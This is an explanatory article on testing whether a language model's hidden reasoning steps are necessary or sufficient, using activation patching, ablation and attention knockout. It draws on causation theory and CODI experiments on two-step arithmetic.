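Ann's problem has a bridge value of 7 and an answer of 14. Ben's has a bridge value of 5 and an answer of 4. Researchers take the thought that seems to hold Ann's 7 and write it into Ben's run. If the model then subtracts 1 from Ann's 7, as Ben's problem requires, it will answer 6, which is not the answer to either problem.

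| Answer after the patch | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 6 | The model used the 7 in Ben's subtraction |
| 14 | The state carried Ann's answer, or the 7 together with the instruction to double |
| 4 | The patch had no effect, or Ben's own value prevailed |
| Any other number | The patch disrupted the calculation |

If Ben had doubled his marbles too, the model would have answered 14 whether the patch carried the 7 or the 14, so the test could not have shown which one it carried.

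In *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) applied this test to small GPT-2-style models they had trained on invented facts. Each question starts with an entity e₁ and applies two relations in turn, so its answer is r₂(r₁(e₁)). They patched the state that seemed to hold r₁(e₁) into a question that normally leads to r₇(r₆(e₅)), and counted a success only if the model answered r₇(r₁(e₁)). Most successes came from the middle layers at the position of r₁. Early in training, when the model had only memorised its examples, the logit lens could already read the intermediate entity in 92.1% of cases for one class of facts, but patching its state into another question almost never worked.

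A patched model may also answer correctly because the run receiving the patch already contains the answer. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a test in which researchers replace an intermediate entity's state at layer 5 with a state for the same entity from another context, then check whether the model still answers correctly. By that layer, the position of the second relation may already hold the answer, so the researchers also replace the state there with one from a question that has a different answer. A correct response must then depend on the patched entity.

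Many experiments on two-step recall do not vary the last step. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, asked Qwen2.5-7B for "the capital of the country where the city of X is located". Replacing the whole state at the city's last token with the state for a city in another country changed the answer to that country's capital in 82 to 84% of prompts. Merin interprets this as the model using the country, which the prompt never names. But "capital" comes before the city in the prompt, so the patched state could already hold the capital. Merin then replaced only the directions that distinguish countries, which changed 79% of answers, but each country has one capital, so those directions may distinguish capitals too. Patching the state into a prompt that asks for the country's currency would help to show whether the state carries the country or only its capital.

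A recombined answer still doesn't prove that the patched state contained the bridge value. Ann's thought might have contained the 3 and the 4 separately, and the model might have added them after the patch. Merin found something like this in another experiment, on problems of the form a = k ± b, where b is the sum or difference of two digits. The two problems in each pair had the same answer but different values of b and k. For example, if the receiver is 4 + 2 = 6 and the donor is 1 + 5 = 6, patching in the donor's b should give 4 + 5 = 9.

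Replacing the whole state at the end of b's equation gave the predicted answer in 87% of 1,000 pairs. However, the equation ends with one of the two digits, and replacing only the part that encoded this digit worked in 88% of pairs, while replacing the part specific to b worked in 4%. Most of the recombined answers therefore came from a copied input, which the model later combined with the rest of the receiving problem.

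Ding, Huang and Yang (2026), in *SCIT*, approached the problem by varying the donor. In one of their examples, Alice has 7 red balls and 8 blue ones and gives away 2 red ones, leaving 13. An exact donor leaves her with 11 red balls and the same 8 blue ones, making the target answer 19. The donor's own answer is also 19, so success alone would not rule out leakage. Ding and colleagues therefore added donors that shared only the answer, and others that shared the 11 but had a different number of blue balls.

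In a GPT-2 version of CODI, Ding and colleagues patched the vectors that later positions read through attention. With exact donors, the model preferred the target to the other candidate answers in 87.5 to 90.8% of cases, even when they patched only two layers. Donors that shared just the answer had a much weaker effect. They also reject a reusable intermediate value as the main explanation and conclude that the patched states work only as part of a matching problem, which is a third possibility besides leakage and a reusable value.

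### Controls for a successful patch

Any overwrite might change an answer by disturbing the model, and some will produce the expected answer by chance. Researchers use several controls to find out how often this happens:

- **No patch and self-patch.** The receiver runs unaltered, and then again with its own saved state written back. The two outputs should match, and a difference points to a fault in the procedure.
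- **Random donor.** The patch comes from the same position in an unrelated problem. If it works as well as the intended donor, the value in the patch was not what mattered.
- **Wrong-step donor.** The patch comes from the right problem but a different thought. Success here means either that the effect is not specific to the chosen step or that both thoughts hold the value.
- **Matched norm.** The patch is a random change of the same size as the real one.

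*Benchmarking Arabic Dialects for Math Problems* (2026) requires the real patch to beat a self-patch, a patch from an unmatched problem, and a patch to an unrelated stretch of text of the same length. For the matched-norm control, researchers can write

h̃ = h_receiver + ‖h_donor − h_receiver‖ · u

where u is a random direction of length 1. Size alone can matter a great deal. Aswal and colleagues amplified parts of the thoughts by factors of up to 100, and on arithmetic problems random directions changed answers about as often as the directions that most affected the model's loss. At ordinary sizes, though, a random change is an easy control to beat, because later layers may ignore most random directions. A real thought from an unrelated problem is a harder test, since it has the form that those layers normally receive.

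When researchers patch only part of a state, they also need to measure the effect of patching the whole state. In Merin's capital-city experiment, replacing the whole state changed 85% of answers, and replacing a random set of directions changed none. Replacing only the country's directions changed 79%, which was close to the most that a patch at that position could achieve. If patching the whole state had also failed to change the answers, a failure of the smaller patch would not have been evidence about which directions the model uses.

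### Patching intermediate values into CODI

In 2025, Cywiński and colleagues ran patching experiments on a CODI model based on Llama 3.2 1B. They wrote 20 templates for three-step problems and filled them with numbers from 1 to 10, giving 1,000 prompts for most of their tests. In one template, a team starts with 3 members and recruits 5 more, and then each member recruits 2 more people. The steps are 3 + 5 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16 and 8 + 16 = 24. The logit lens showed the first intermediate value strongly at the third thought and the second at the fifth. It did not show the final answer at any thought, which they attribute to training solutions that left out the last step. The absence of the final answer makes answer leakage less likely, although the lens can miss information.

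They first overwrote one thought at a time in otherwise normal runs, using 10 combinations of numbers in each template. They replaced the thought with an average of thoughts from other prompts with the same intermediate values, an average from prompts with different values, or a random vector. At the third and fifth thoughts, averages with different values clearly lowered accuracy, while averages with the same values left it unchanged. Neither kind of average made a difference at the other positions. Even random vectors did no harm at the last two positions. This test is more informative than an ordinary ablation because the same-value averages replaced nearly everything in the thought except the intermediate values without lowering accuracy.

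Next they tested whether a new value would change the answer predictably. They replaced the fifth thought with an average for a chosen second value and counted how often the model gave the answer that this value implied. In the team problem, replacing 16 with 20 should give 8 + 20 = 28. Some averages came from the same template and others from different ones, and in a third condition they also patched every layer at that position. The model almost never gave the expected answer without a patch. It gave that answer much more often under all three kinds of patch than with no patch or a random vector, so disruption alone can't explain the result.

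The different-template condition is the most useful one here because a copied answer would be unlikely to match the prediction so often. Its donor thoughts came from problems with different wording and, where the last step differed, different answers. The success rate was still not very high. The patch changed only one thought, and the context opposed it because the team problem still contained the 3, the 5 and the 2.

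In the last experiment, Cywiński and colleagues built a nearly neutral context by filling each template with 50 different sets of numbers and averaging the model's activations on the question. This blurred the particular numbers but kept the structure of the problem. With this context, the model almost never answered correctly. Putting back the original thoughts raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points, a recovery of roughly 0.36 relative to the normal accuracy of 55%. Averaged thoughts from other prompts with the same intermediate values did equally well, while averages from prompts with different values restored nothing.

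These results suggest that the intermediate values account for most of what the thoughts could contribute in that setting. The patch supplied the thoughts together, so the results do not show that either value was enough alone. A recovery of 0.36 also does not mean that the model uses the thoughts poorly. If the last step of a template needs another number from the question, the averaging has removed that number, and thoughts that carry only the two intermediate values could not restore the answer.

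The templates were simple, each with exactly two intermediate values, so the experiments don't show how the model handles less regular problems. Cywiński and colleagues also found that the model could partly work out both intermediate values and the answer while reading the question. Patching a thought didn't change the question, so these partial results still supported the original value, which may be why patching a single thought often failed to change the answer.

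## Why redundancy makes the two tests disagree

When thoughts A and B in the egg problem both hold the 12, each can be sufficient for the answer while neither is necessary, because they form an OR structure, in which the model needs only one of them.

In an AND structure, the model needs both thoughts, A and B, to produce the answer. For example, A might hold the 12 and B the 5, while the neutral context gives neither number ("A tray holds some eggs. A cook uses a few of them."). Ablating either thought removes the answer, and patching in only one does not produce it.

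| Intervention | OR structure | AND structure |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate A or B alone | Answer survives | Answer fails |
| Ablate both | Answer fails | Answer fails |
| Patch A or B alone | Answer appears | No answer |
| Patch both | Answer appears | Answer appears |

Heimersheim and Nanda point out that researchers who ablate one part at a time miss both halves of an OR, while those who patch one part at a time miss both halves of an AND.

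### Ablating some steps means patching the rest

Let N be the set of all steps and routes that carry relevant information. Let Y(C) be the model's output when the steps in C have their clean values and everything else in N has neutral values. Ablating a set S in the clean run gives Y(N ∖ S), where N ∖ S means everything in N except S. Patching a set C into the neutral context gives Y(C). If C is everything except S, the two procedures produce the same run:

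ablating S in the clean run = Y(N ∖ S) = patching N ∖ S into the neutral context

With two steps there are only four possible runs, and each has a name in both vocabularies:

| Steps with clean values | As an ablation | As a patch | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Clean run | Both patched | 7 | 7 |
| A only | B ablated | A patched | 7 | No 7 |
| B only | A ablated | B patched | 7 | No 7 |
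| Neither | Both ablated | Neutral context | No 7 | No 7 |

With two reasoning steps, A and B, finding that A is not needed means that B is enough, but it doesn't show what A could do alone. Ablating each step and then patching each step runs the same two experiments twice, because ablating A and patching B both leave only B clean, and vice versa. The results seem to conflict because ablation compares these runs with the clean run, while patching compares them with the neutral context. With six steps, the two tests no longer run the same experiments, since a single ablation leaves five clean steps and a single patch supplies only one.

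The identity depends on N including every route. In the egg problem, the 3 and the 4 in the question are also a route. Ablating the second thought leaves those numbers in place, but the "some eggs" context lacks them, so patching the other five thoughts into that context is not the same as the ablation. Both tests must also use the same neutral values. If researchers ablate with zeros but patch into a run whose other thoughts are ordinary vectors, they are comparing different runs.

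Each step must also keep its assigned value when an earlier step changes, but an ordinary ablation lets the model recompute the later thoughts. Suppose B gets its 12 by copying A. Ablating A and recomputing B removes both copies, so the model no longer answers correctly. If researchers instead hold B at its clean value, the model still answers correctly, as the identity predicts. An ablation report should therefore state whether the researchers recomputed the later thoughts or held them fixed.

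Researchers who study circuits often test whether a circuit is sufficient by ablating everything outside it. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of a protein model, describes setting all components to zero except a chosen subset and checking whether the subset reproduces the behaviour. The components in the subset still compute their outputs, but the ablation may have changed their inputs. Patching is an easier test to pass because it inserts the components' clean outputs instead.

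### Disagreements that come from the metric

Few real effects are all-or-nothing. Suppose a model chooses between 7 and one other answer, and that its logit difference in favour of 7 is

z = 4(A + B) − 3

where A and B equal 1 when the step has its clean value and 0 when it has a neutral one. The probability of 7 is then 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

| Clean steps | Logit difference | Probability of 7 |
|---|---|---|
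| Both | 5 | 0.993 |
| One | 1 | 0.731 |
| Neither | −3 | 0.047 |

On the logit scale, ablating one step removes 4 of the 8 units in the full range and patching one step restores 4, so both effects are 50% and there is no redundancy. The same ablation lowers the probability from 0.993 to 0.731, which is 28% of the full range, while the same patch raises it from 0.047 to 0.731, which is 72%. A researcher who used only probabilities might wrongly conclude that each step is nearly sufficient but hardly necessary, and so that the model is redundant.

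The steps falsely appear fully redundant if we count only the model's answers. The model still prefers 7 with one clean step, so no single ablation changes its answer and every single patch restores it. If the logit difference with no clean steps is −5 instead of −3, the differences for two, one and zero clean steps become 3, −1 and −5, with probabilities of 0.953, 0.269 and 0.007. One ablation then removes 72% of the probability range and one patch restores 28%. The answers follow an AND pattern, since the model prefers 7 only when both steps are clean. Each step still adds exactly 4 to the logit difference, so the choice of metric alone can create a disagreement in either direction.

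One way to check for this is to measure all four runs and calculate

I = m(both) − m(A only) − m(B only) + m(neither)

where m is the chosen metric. If the steps simply add up, I is 0. It is negative when they can replace each other and positive when they depend on each other. In the first example I is 0 on the logit scale but −0.42 on the probability scale. The logit difference suits this check because, as Heimersheim and Nanda explain, it is a mostly linear function of the residual stream.

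An OR pattern can also come from redundancy inside the network, which a different output metric would not remove. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes two neurons that each push a third close to its maximum. When both are active, the third rises only slightly further, so removing just one of them has little effect. However, Mueller also noted that, as of 2024, nobody had shown this kind of simultaneous redundancy in a large language model, and that several causes of the same effect usually add up.

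Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, used a similar four-run design on written reasoning. They made small random changes to the numbers in one step, with the earlier steps either intact or changed in the same way, and recorded the probability of the model's original answer. They measured necessity by the step's effect in the intact context and sufficiency by its effect in the altered context. The two measures could differ for the same step. Some of that difference may come from using probabilities, because the measures would then differ even if the step and its context contributed additively to the logits. The altered context also contains wrong numbers, so it works against the original answer rather than being neutral.

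Zhao and colleagues then average the sizes of the two effects into one score. A step with effects of 0.6 and 0 gets the same score, 0.3, as a step with two effects of 0.3, so the score can be used to find steps that matter but not to tell whether they are replaceable.

### AND, OR and additive connections in GPT-2

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) used the disagreement between the tests to classify connections inside GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The researchers searched for important connections twice, once by replacing clean activations with ones from an altered sentence and once by replacing the altered sentence's activations with clean ones. They labelled a connection AND if only the first search found it, OR if only the second did, and ADDER if both did.

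Chen and colleagues then removed one or two connections leading into the same component. For AND connections, removing two changed the output about as much as removing one. For OR connections, removing one had little effect. For ADDER connections, removing two had a much larger effect than removing one. These results fit the labels, and they are useful evidence because the original sorting did not use the pairs. They also found that OR connections almost always came from components with the same function, while AND connections typically came from components with different functions.

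The labels still depend on a cut-off. If one search keeps more connections than the other, some ADDER connections are mislabelled as AND or OR. Chen and colleagues addressed this by having both searches keep about the same number, and they acknowledge that this depends on an assumption about when the searches are comparable. The example above suggests another difficulty, because an additive connection can have a small effect in one direction and a large one in the other. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) uses the same sorting rule, so the same caution applies.

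### Sets that are enough and sets that break the answer

Single tests can also agree and still be misleading. Suppose thought A holds the 3, thought B holds the 4 and thought C holds the 12. The model can subtract the 5 from C directly, or multiply A by B first, so it needs either C or both A and B.

No single ablation breaks the answer, and the only single patch that works is C. Both tests therefore make A and B look irrelevant, but together they are enough, and each is necessary once C is gone. Researchers can discover this only by ablating or patching several steps at once, and they can't work out the combined effect by adding up the effects of single interventions. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) studied models in which two neurons carried much of a true-or-false verdict. At small doses, disturbing both neurons together changed the contributions of later components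 by more than the sum of the separate effects.

Two kinds of set summarise the results of all possible joint interventions. A minimal sufficient set produces the answer when patched into the neutral context, but fails if any of its members are left out. A minimal breaking set destroys the answer when ablated, but no smaller part of it does. In this example:

- the minimal sufficient sets are {C} and {A, B};
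- the minimal breaking sets are {A, C} and {B, C}.

The minimal sufficient sets determine the minimal breaking sets, and vice versa. To break the answer, an ablation has to remove at least one member of every sufficient set, because any set left whole would still produce the answer. The minimal breaking sets for {C} and {A, B} are therefore {A, C} and {B, C}. Each includes at least one member of both sufficient sets, and would not if any member were dropped. Applying the same rule to {A, C} and {B, C} gives {C} and {A, B} again. Mathematicians call a set chosen this way a minimal hitting set.

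*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) established this relationship for classifiers, with input features in place of reasoning steps. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) contains a small example of the AND pattern, in which features 2 and 3 together form the only minimal sufficient set and each alone is a minimal breaking set. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes a similar relationship between circuits and the small "blocking" subgraphs that stop them from working.

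The relationship requires a monotone system, in which restoring another clean step never destroys an answer already there. For classifiers, the definition of sufficiency guarantees this, because a set of features counts as sufficient only if the prediction holds whatever values the other features take. In an experiment that uses only one set of neutral values, this condition can fail.

Hadad and colleagues describe a toy network that combines its components by exclusive or, so two identical components cancel out. One component outputs the correct answer and two others output the same irrelevant value. Removing either irrelevant component breaks the answer because the other is no longer cancelled. Removing both leaves the answer intact. Single ablations would suggest that all three components are necessary, although one is enough. Language models aren't always monotone either, since adding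 a component can lower performance. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work that found attention heads that consistently do this, so ablating them improves performance.

A model with six thoughts has 2⁶ = 64 subsets of thoughts that could keep their clean values, which is few enough to test them all. The clean run, the neutral context, six single ablations and six single patches cover 14 of these subsets, leaving 50 untested. Treating the numbers in the question as a seventh route doubles the total to 128. Each further component doubles it again, so nobody can test every combination of a few hundred attention heads.

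Researchers at that scale often use a greedy search, which removes components one at a time and restores any whose removal breaks the behaviour. The result depends on the order of removal. In the three-thought example, a search that starts with A will remove A and B and keep C, while a search that starts with C will remove C and keep A and B. Each search finds a minimal sufficient set but doesn't show that another exists.

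This affects real circuits. Chen and colleagues generated 30 circuits with different random seeds and found that they varied more when the search relied only on ablation than when it also used patching. They also show that a small circuit chosen because it reproduces the behaviour needs just one connection from each OR structure, whereas a circuit chosen because its removal destroys the behaviour must include all of them. The reverse is true for AND structures. Mueller argues that missing redundant components is harmful because models may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, and researchers would then systematically overlook those kinds.

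### What averages over problems hide

A model may also use a step differently from one problem to the next. In these two invented sets of 100 problems, the average results for step A are identical:

| Set of problems | Ablating A breaks the answer | Patching A restores it | Both on the same problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 OR, 50 AND | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 50 where only A matters, 50 where only B matters | 50 | 50 | 50 |

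In the first set, A is never both necessary and sufficient, while in the second it is both on half of the problems and neither on the other half. If n is the share of problems on which A is necessary and s the share on which it is sufficient, the share on which it is both can be anywhere from max(0, n + s − 1) to min(n, s). With n and s at 50%, that range is 0 to 50%, so the averages are not enough to determine how often A is both necessary and sufficient.

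The remedy is to record both results for each problem. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) does this for vision-language models, using questions that the model answers correctly with the original image but incorrectly with a plain grey one. For each question, it records whether replacing selected parts of the model's internal state disrupts the correct answer, and whether restoring those parts recovers it. It then reports how often each test succeeds and how often both succeed on the same question.

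The same problem affects flip rates. Li and colleagues found flip rates of 0.1 to 0.2 for single thoughts on arithmetic. This could mean that a fifth or fewer of the problems depended heavily on the thought, or that the thought had a modest influence on most problems and changed only the closest decisions. A histogram of the change in logit difference on each problem would help distinguish the two.

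### Overdetermination in theories of causation

Philosophers and lawyers knew about the OR problem long before researchers ablated neural networks. The ordinary "but-for" test counts an event as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. A single ablation applies the same test. The test fails under overdetermination, where an outcome has two or more causes that would each have been enough to produce it.

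*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) illustrates this with a forest fire. Lightning strikes a dry forest (L = 1) while an arsonist drops a match (M = 1). If the fire (F) needs both, F = min(L, M), and the lightning and the match each pass the but-for test. If either is enough, F = max(L, M), and neither passes, so by that test the fire has no cause.

Halpern and Pearl's original definition, from 2001, allows the but-for test under a contingency, in which some other variables have different values. If there had been no match, the forest would have burned only if lightning struck, so the lightning counts as a cause. For a reasoning step, this means holding B at its neutral value and comparing the runs with and without A, as a researcher does when patching A into a neutral context. This is a sufficiency test, and A passes it even though it failed the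 necessity test.

Considering a contingency can make an event count as a cause when it was not one. In another of Halpern's examples, a prisoner dies if one person loads a gun and a second fires it, or if a third person loads and fires their own. The first person loads the gun, the second does nothing, and the third shoots and kills the prisoner. The original definition counts the first person's loading as a cause, because it would have mattered if the second person had fired and the third had not. Halpern and Pearl tightened the definition in 2005 to exclude this. Patching carries a similar risk. If the receiving run contains something the clean run lacked, a step may produce the answer there even though it played no part in the clean run.

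Halpern's 2015 definition allows researchers to hold other variables fixed only at their actual values. If lightning and a match were each enough to start the fire, the cause under this definition is the two together, and each is only part of that cause. This corresponds to a minimal breaking set with two members.

The same definition handles preemption, in which one cause acts first and stops a backup from acting. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so Suzy's throw fails the but-for test. But Billy's rock did not actually hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw counts as a cause. Mueller sees the same pattern in self-repair, where later components compensate for an ablation. The matching experiment ablates A while holding the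 backup at its clean-run value.

The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed another answer, the NESS test, which defines a cause as a necessary element of some set of conditions that is sufficient for the outcome. In the three-thought example, A, B and C all pass because each belongs to a minimal sufficient set. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) gives conditions under which a version of this test agrees with the Halpern–Pearl definition. This may be the most useful of these ideas for hidden reasoning, because it identifies a step that both single tests miss. But it still describes what a step could contribute, so a preempted backup can pass without having done anything in the clean run, unless the analysis accounts for which route was active.

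### Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

Pearl turned necessity and sufficiency into probabilities. In the notation of Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, x means that the cause is present and y that the outcome occurs, while x′ and y′ mean that they are absent. A subscript marks an intervention, so y_x is the event that the outcome would occur if the cause were set to present. Then:

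PN = P(y′_x′ | x, y)

PS = P(y_x | x′, y′)

PNS = P(y_x, y′_x′)

The probability of necessity (PN) takes cases where the cause and the outcome were both present, and gives the chance that the outcome would have failed without the cause. The probability of sufficiency (PS) takes cases where both were absent, and gives the chance that adding the cause would have produced the outcome. PNS is the chance, over all cases, that the outcome occurs with the cause and fails without it. The three are related by

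PNS = P(x, y) · PN + P(x′, y′) · PS

Redundancy separates PN from PS because the two measures select different cases. Suppose that A and B are each present in 80% of runs, independently of each other:

| Structure | PN of A | PS of A | PNS of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| AND | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

In the OR structure, removing A breaks the answer only in the 20% of runs where B is absent. A failed run contains neither step, so adding A always fixes it. In the AND structure, a successful run contains both steps, so removing A always breaks it. Adding A to a failed run helps only when B is present.

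In medicine, nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment, so PNS usually has to be estimated from group averages. If 80% recover with the treatment and 30% without, Tian and Pearl's bounds place PNS between 50% and 70%. The lower figure is exact if the treatment never prevents a recovery that would otherwise have happened, an assumption called monotonicity. If a language model always gives the same output for the same input, researchers can run each problem with and without the reasoning step and count the problems it solves only with the step. They can also count the problems it solves only without the step, and so test monotonicity instead of assuming it.

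Random sampling of answers brings back some of the uncertainty, because a run can succeed once and fail when repeated. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) replaces monotonicity with a weaker condition, that the cause does not lower the probability of the outcome in any underlying state. Under that condition, the formulas that are exact in the deterministic case give only lower bounds.

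Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, adapt these probabilities to written steps. They apply sufficiency to the whole chain, which counts as sufficient if it leads to the correct answer. They apply necessity to one step at a time, by replacing the step, having a model write new later steps and checking the result. For a chain S that always gives the correct answer y, and an altered chain S̄ with one step replaced, their formula simplifies to

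PNS = 1 − P(answer = y | do(S̄))

The procedure generates several continuations, and a second model scores each for coherence and logic as well as for its answer. The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is 1 minus the average score, and the procedure deletes any step whose PNS falls below a threshold. On GSM8K, one version of the procedure shortened the solutions of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model from an average of 8.1 steps to 2.0, while accuracy rose from 90% to 97%.

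The method works well for removing unneeded text, but its PNS for a step measures only necessity, because the sufficiency part applies to the complete chain. A step that states the 12 would score close to 0 if the model could easily reach the answer another way, even if that step alone would be enough to produce the answer when added to a context without the 12. In one version, a different, stronger model writes the replacement steps. A low score then means that some capable solver can reach the answer without the step, which is weak evidence about whether the original model used it.

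## One intermediate value tested in several ways

Liang and Pan ran several of these tests on the same bridge value in a three-layer CODI model, and the results seem to contradict each other. Patching one position completely restores the right answer, but that position barely helps when it is the only one the model can read the value from. The third and fourth thoughts show the opposite pattern.

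### A two-step problem with remainders

The task uses arithmetic modulo 50, in which only the remainder after division by 50 counts, so 55 becomes 5. Each problem gives the model three inputs between 1 and 49, and the model has to compute

s2 = x1·x2 + 1 (mod 50)

answer = s2·x3 + 1 (mod 50)

The bridge value is s2. If the inputs are 6, 9 and 7, then s2 is 6 × 9 + 1 = 55, which becomes 5, and the answer is 5 × 7 + 1 = 36.

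The model reads the three inputs and a start marker, generates six thoughts, reads an end marker, and then predicts the answer at a final position, called the answer position.

### Where the bridge value is readable

The logit lens gave s2 a probability of 0.36 to 0.71 at the six thoughts, averaged over layers and test problems. Linear probes did better, reading s2 almost perfectly from all six thoughts, while guessing among the 50 possible values would be right 2% of the time. The probes could also read s2 at the start marker from the second layer onwards.

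Probes could not read the last input, x3, from any of the thoughts, but they could read it at the end marker (almost perfectly) and at the answer position (about 85% of the time). Several attention heads at those two positions also attended strongly to x3 in the question. Liang and Pan infer that the thoughts carry s2, that x3 reaches the end of the sequence more or less directly, and that the model combines the two at the answer position. Aswal and colleagues found readable intermediate values even in control models, so this account needs support from interventions.

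### Restoring clean states after changing one input

Liang and Pan corrupted one input by doubling it, then restored clean states one position and one layer at a time. In the example, doubling x2 from 9 to 18 changes s2 from 5 to 9 and the answer from 36 to 14. The receiving run is therefore an opposing context, because the start marker and the thoughts all have access to inputs that imply an s2 of 9.

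Doubling x2 leaves the correct answer unchanged whenever x1·x2·x3 is a multiple of 50, which is true of about 11% of possible problems. Liang and Pan's measure, which applies the usual recovery formula to accuracy, allows for this.

Restoring the start marker's state after the second layer recovered 100% of the lost accuracy. Restoring the first thought recovered about 80%, and restoring the second recovered about 70% in the earlier layers. Restoring the third or any later thought recovered 0%. Liang and Pan conclude that the computation that matters happens early, and that six thoughts are probably more than this task needs.

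Doubling x3 instead leaves s2 at 5 and changes the answer to 5 × 14 + 1 = 71, which is 21 modulo 50. Restoring any of the six thoughts at any layer recovered nothing, while restoring the answer position's state after the second layer recovered 100%. That patch would have worked whether the state held the original x3 or the finished 36, so it is weaker evidence that x3 travels separately than the probes, the attention patterns and the failure at the thoughts.

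### Cutting the answer position off from the thoughts

Another way to test the thoughts is to stop the answer position from reading them. An attention head at position t gives position j the weight

α(t→j) = softmax over j of (q_t · k_j / √d + m_tj)

where q_t and k_j are vectors computed from the two positions, d is their length and m_tj is normally 0 for earlier positions. Setting m_tj to minus infinity makes the weight 0, so no information passes directly from j to t in that head. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) used this method, called attention knockout, to find where a model's last position collects the information it needs to complete a fact. It blocked the connections within a few neighbouring layers at a time and found that information about the relation arrived first, followed by information about the subject.

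Liang and Pan blocked the answer position from reading any of the six thoughts or either marker. The model still computed its thoughts, and the answer position could read the question. Accuracy fell to 3.8%. If every input from 1 to 49 is equally likely, a model that always answered 1 would be right 3.9% of the time, so the blocked model did no better than a fixed guess. The answer position evidently does not work out s2 from the question alone.

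They then reopened one position at a time. The table sets these results beside the recoveries from the experiment that doubled x2.

| Position | Recovery when restored after doubling x2 | Accuracy when it is the only one open |
|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 100% (after layer 2) | 4.9% |
| Thought 1 | about 80% | 87% |
| Thought 2 | about 70% (earlier layers) | 97% |
| Thought 3 | 0% | 94% |
| Thought 4 | 0% | 80% |
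| Thought 5 | 0% | 47% |
| Thought 6 | 0% | 28% |

The model answered 97% of problems correctly with the second thought unblocked and the other seven positions still blocked, so the blocking did not cause the collapse simply by disrupting the model. This result also supports Liang and Pan's suggestion that six thoughts are too many, since the second thought cannot depend on the four that follow it.

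Probe accuracy did not decline as the values in the last column did. The probes read s2 almost perfectly from the sixth thought, but the model answered 28% of problems correctly when it could read from that thought alone. The sixth thought may contain s2 in a form that the answer position cannot use well.

If the accuracies come from the same test problems, the second and third thoughts must both have been enough, each by itself, on at least 91% of those problems (97 + 94 − 100). The same must be true of all the first three thoughts on at least 78%. This is much more direct evidence of redundancy than a flip rate that stays low when researchers ablate one thought, because each copy was tested separately and found to be enough.

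Liang and Pan report results for blocking everything and for leaving one position open, but not for blocking a single position. Blocking one would probably leave accuracy at about 94% or higher, provided that the extra open positions don't interfere. If the second thought were blocked, the answer position could still read the third, which gives 94% alone, and if any other single thought were blocked, it could still read the second, which gives 97%. If accuracy did hold up, the answer position would need to read at least one thought, but not any particular one. Several of the thoughts would then each be a minimal sufficient set on most problems.

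### A source is not always a route

The start marker has the best result in one column of the table and the worst in the other. This is possible because the model can use information stored at the marker without the answer position reading it there.

In Shen and colleagues' published code for CODI, the final hidden state at the start marker passes through the small projection network and becomes the input to the first thought. Later thoughts can also attend to the marker. When Liang and Pan restored the 5 at the marker, the model recomputed all six thoughts from it, and the answer position could read the 5 from those thoughts. In the blocking experiment, the marker also held the right value and had passed it to the thoughts, but the answer position could no longer read the thoughts and got almost nothing from the marker itself.

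The marker is a source of the bridge value but not a route to the answer. A position is a source if its contents affect the answer by any path, including through later positions, and a route if the answer position reads the value from it directly. Ordinary patching tests for a source, because everything downstream of the patch can change. Blocking the answer position from attending to an earlier position tests for a route, because it removes that connection and leaves the earlier states unchanged. The first two thoughts pass both tests. Path patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda also discuss, separates sources from routes in the same way, by changing what one component passes to another while keeping its other effects fixed.

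The answer position may not use the marker because s2 becomes available there too late. Probes could read s2 at the marker only after the second layer, so the third layer's attention would be the first able to collect it, leaving a single MLP to multiply it by x3. The first thought receives the marker's final state as input, so it has s2 from the beginning. The answer position can therefore use an earlier layer to collect s2 from a thought, leaving more layers for the multiplication. Liang and Pan did not test this explanation.

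A researcher with only the patching result might have concluded that the model stores s2 at the start marker and looks it up there when it answers, while the marker would have seemed irrelevant to a researcher with only the blocking result.

### The same thought in a neutral and an opposing context

The third thought is enough for 94% of problems when it is the only thought the answer position can read, but restoring it after x2 has changed recovers nothing. Both experiments test whether the third thought is sufficient, and they differ in what the rest of the run supplies.

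Blocking the other positions leaves the context close to neutral, so no other information competes with the third thought. The question still contains x1 and x2, but the 3.8% result shows that the answer position can't use them to get s2.

After the doubling of x2, the patch in the example writes a 5 into the third thought, but the earlier start marker and first two thoughts still carry the 9. The model recomputes thoughts four to six, and it can draw on those 9s as well as the patched 5. The answer position can then get the 9 by at least two strong routes.

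Patching the first thought works much better because later thoughts can take their value from it, so the patch probably changes several copies at once. A thought's position therefore affects the result of this test, whatever the thought contains. The zeros for thoughts three to six show only that patching these thoughts could not override the earlier ones.

The 94% also doesn't show how much the model relies on the third thought in a clean run. Attention weights at a position add up to 1, so blocking seven positions shifts their share to the ones still open, and the third thought may have received far more attention than usual. It can supply the value when nothing else does, but in a clean run the answer position might get most of that information from the first two thoughts.

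Liang and Pan also ran a swap, copying states from a problem with the same x3 but a different s2. For the example, the donor could be 4, 3 and 7, with an s2 of 13 and an answer of 13 × 7 + 1 = 92, which becomes 42. If the patched state determines the value the model uses, the answer should change from 36 to 42.

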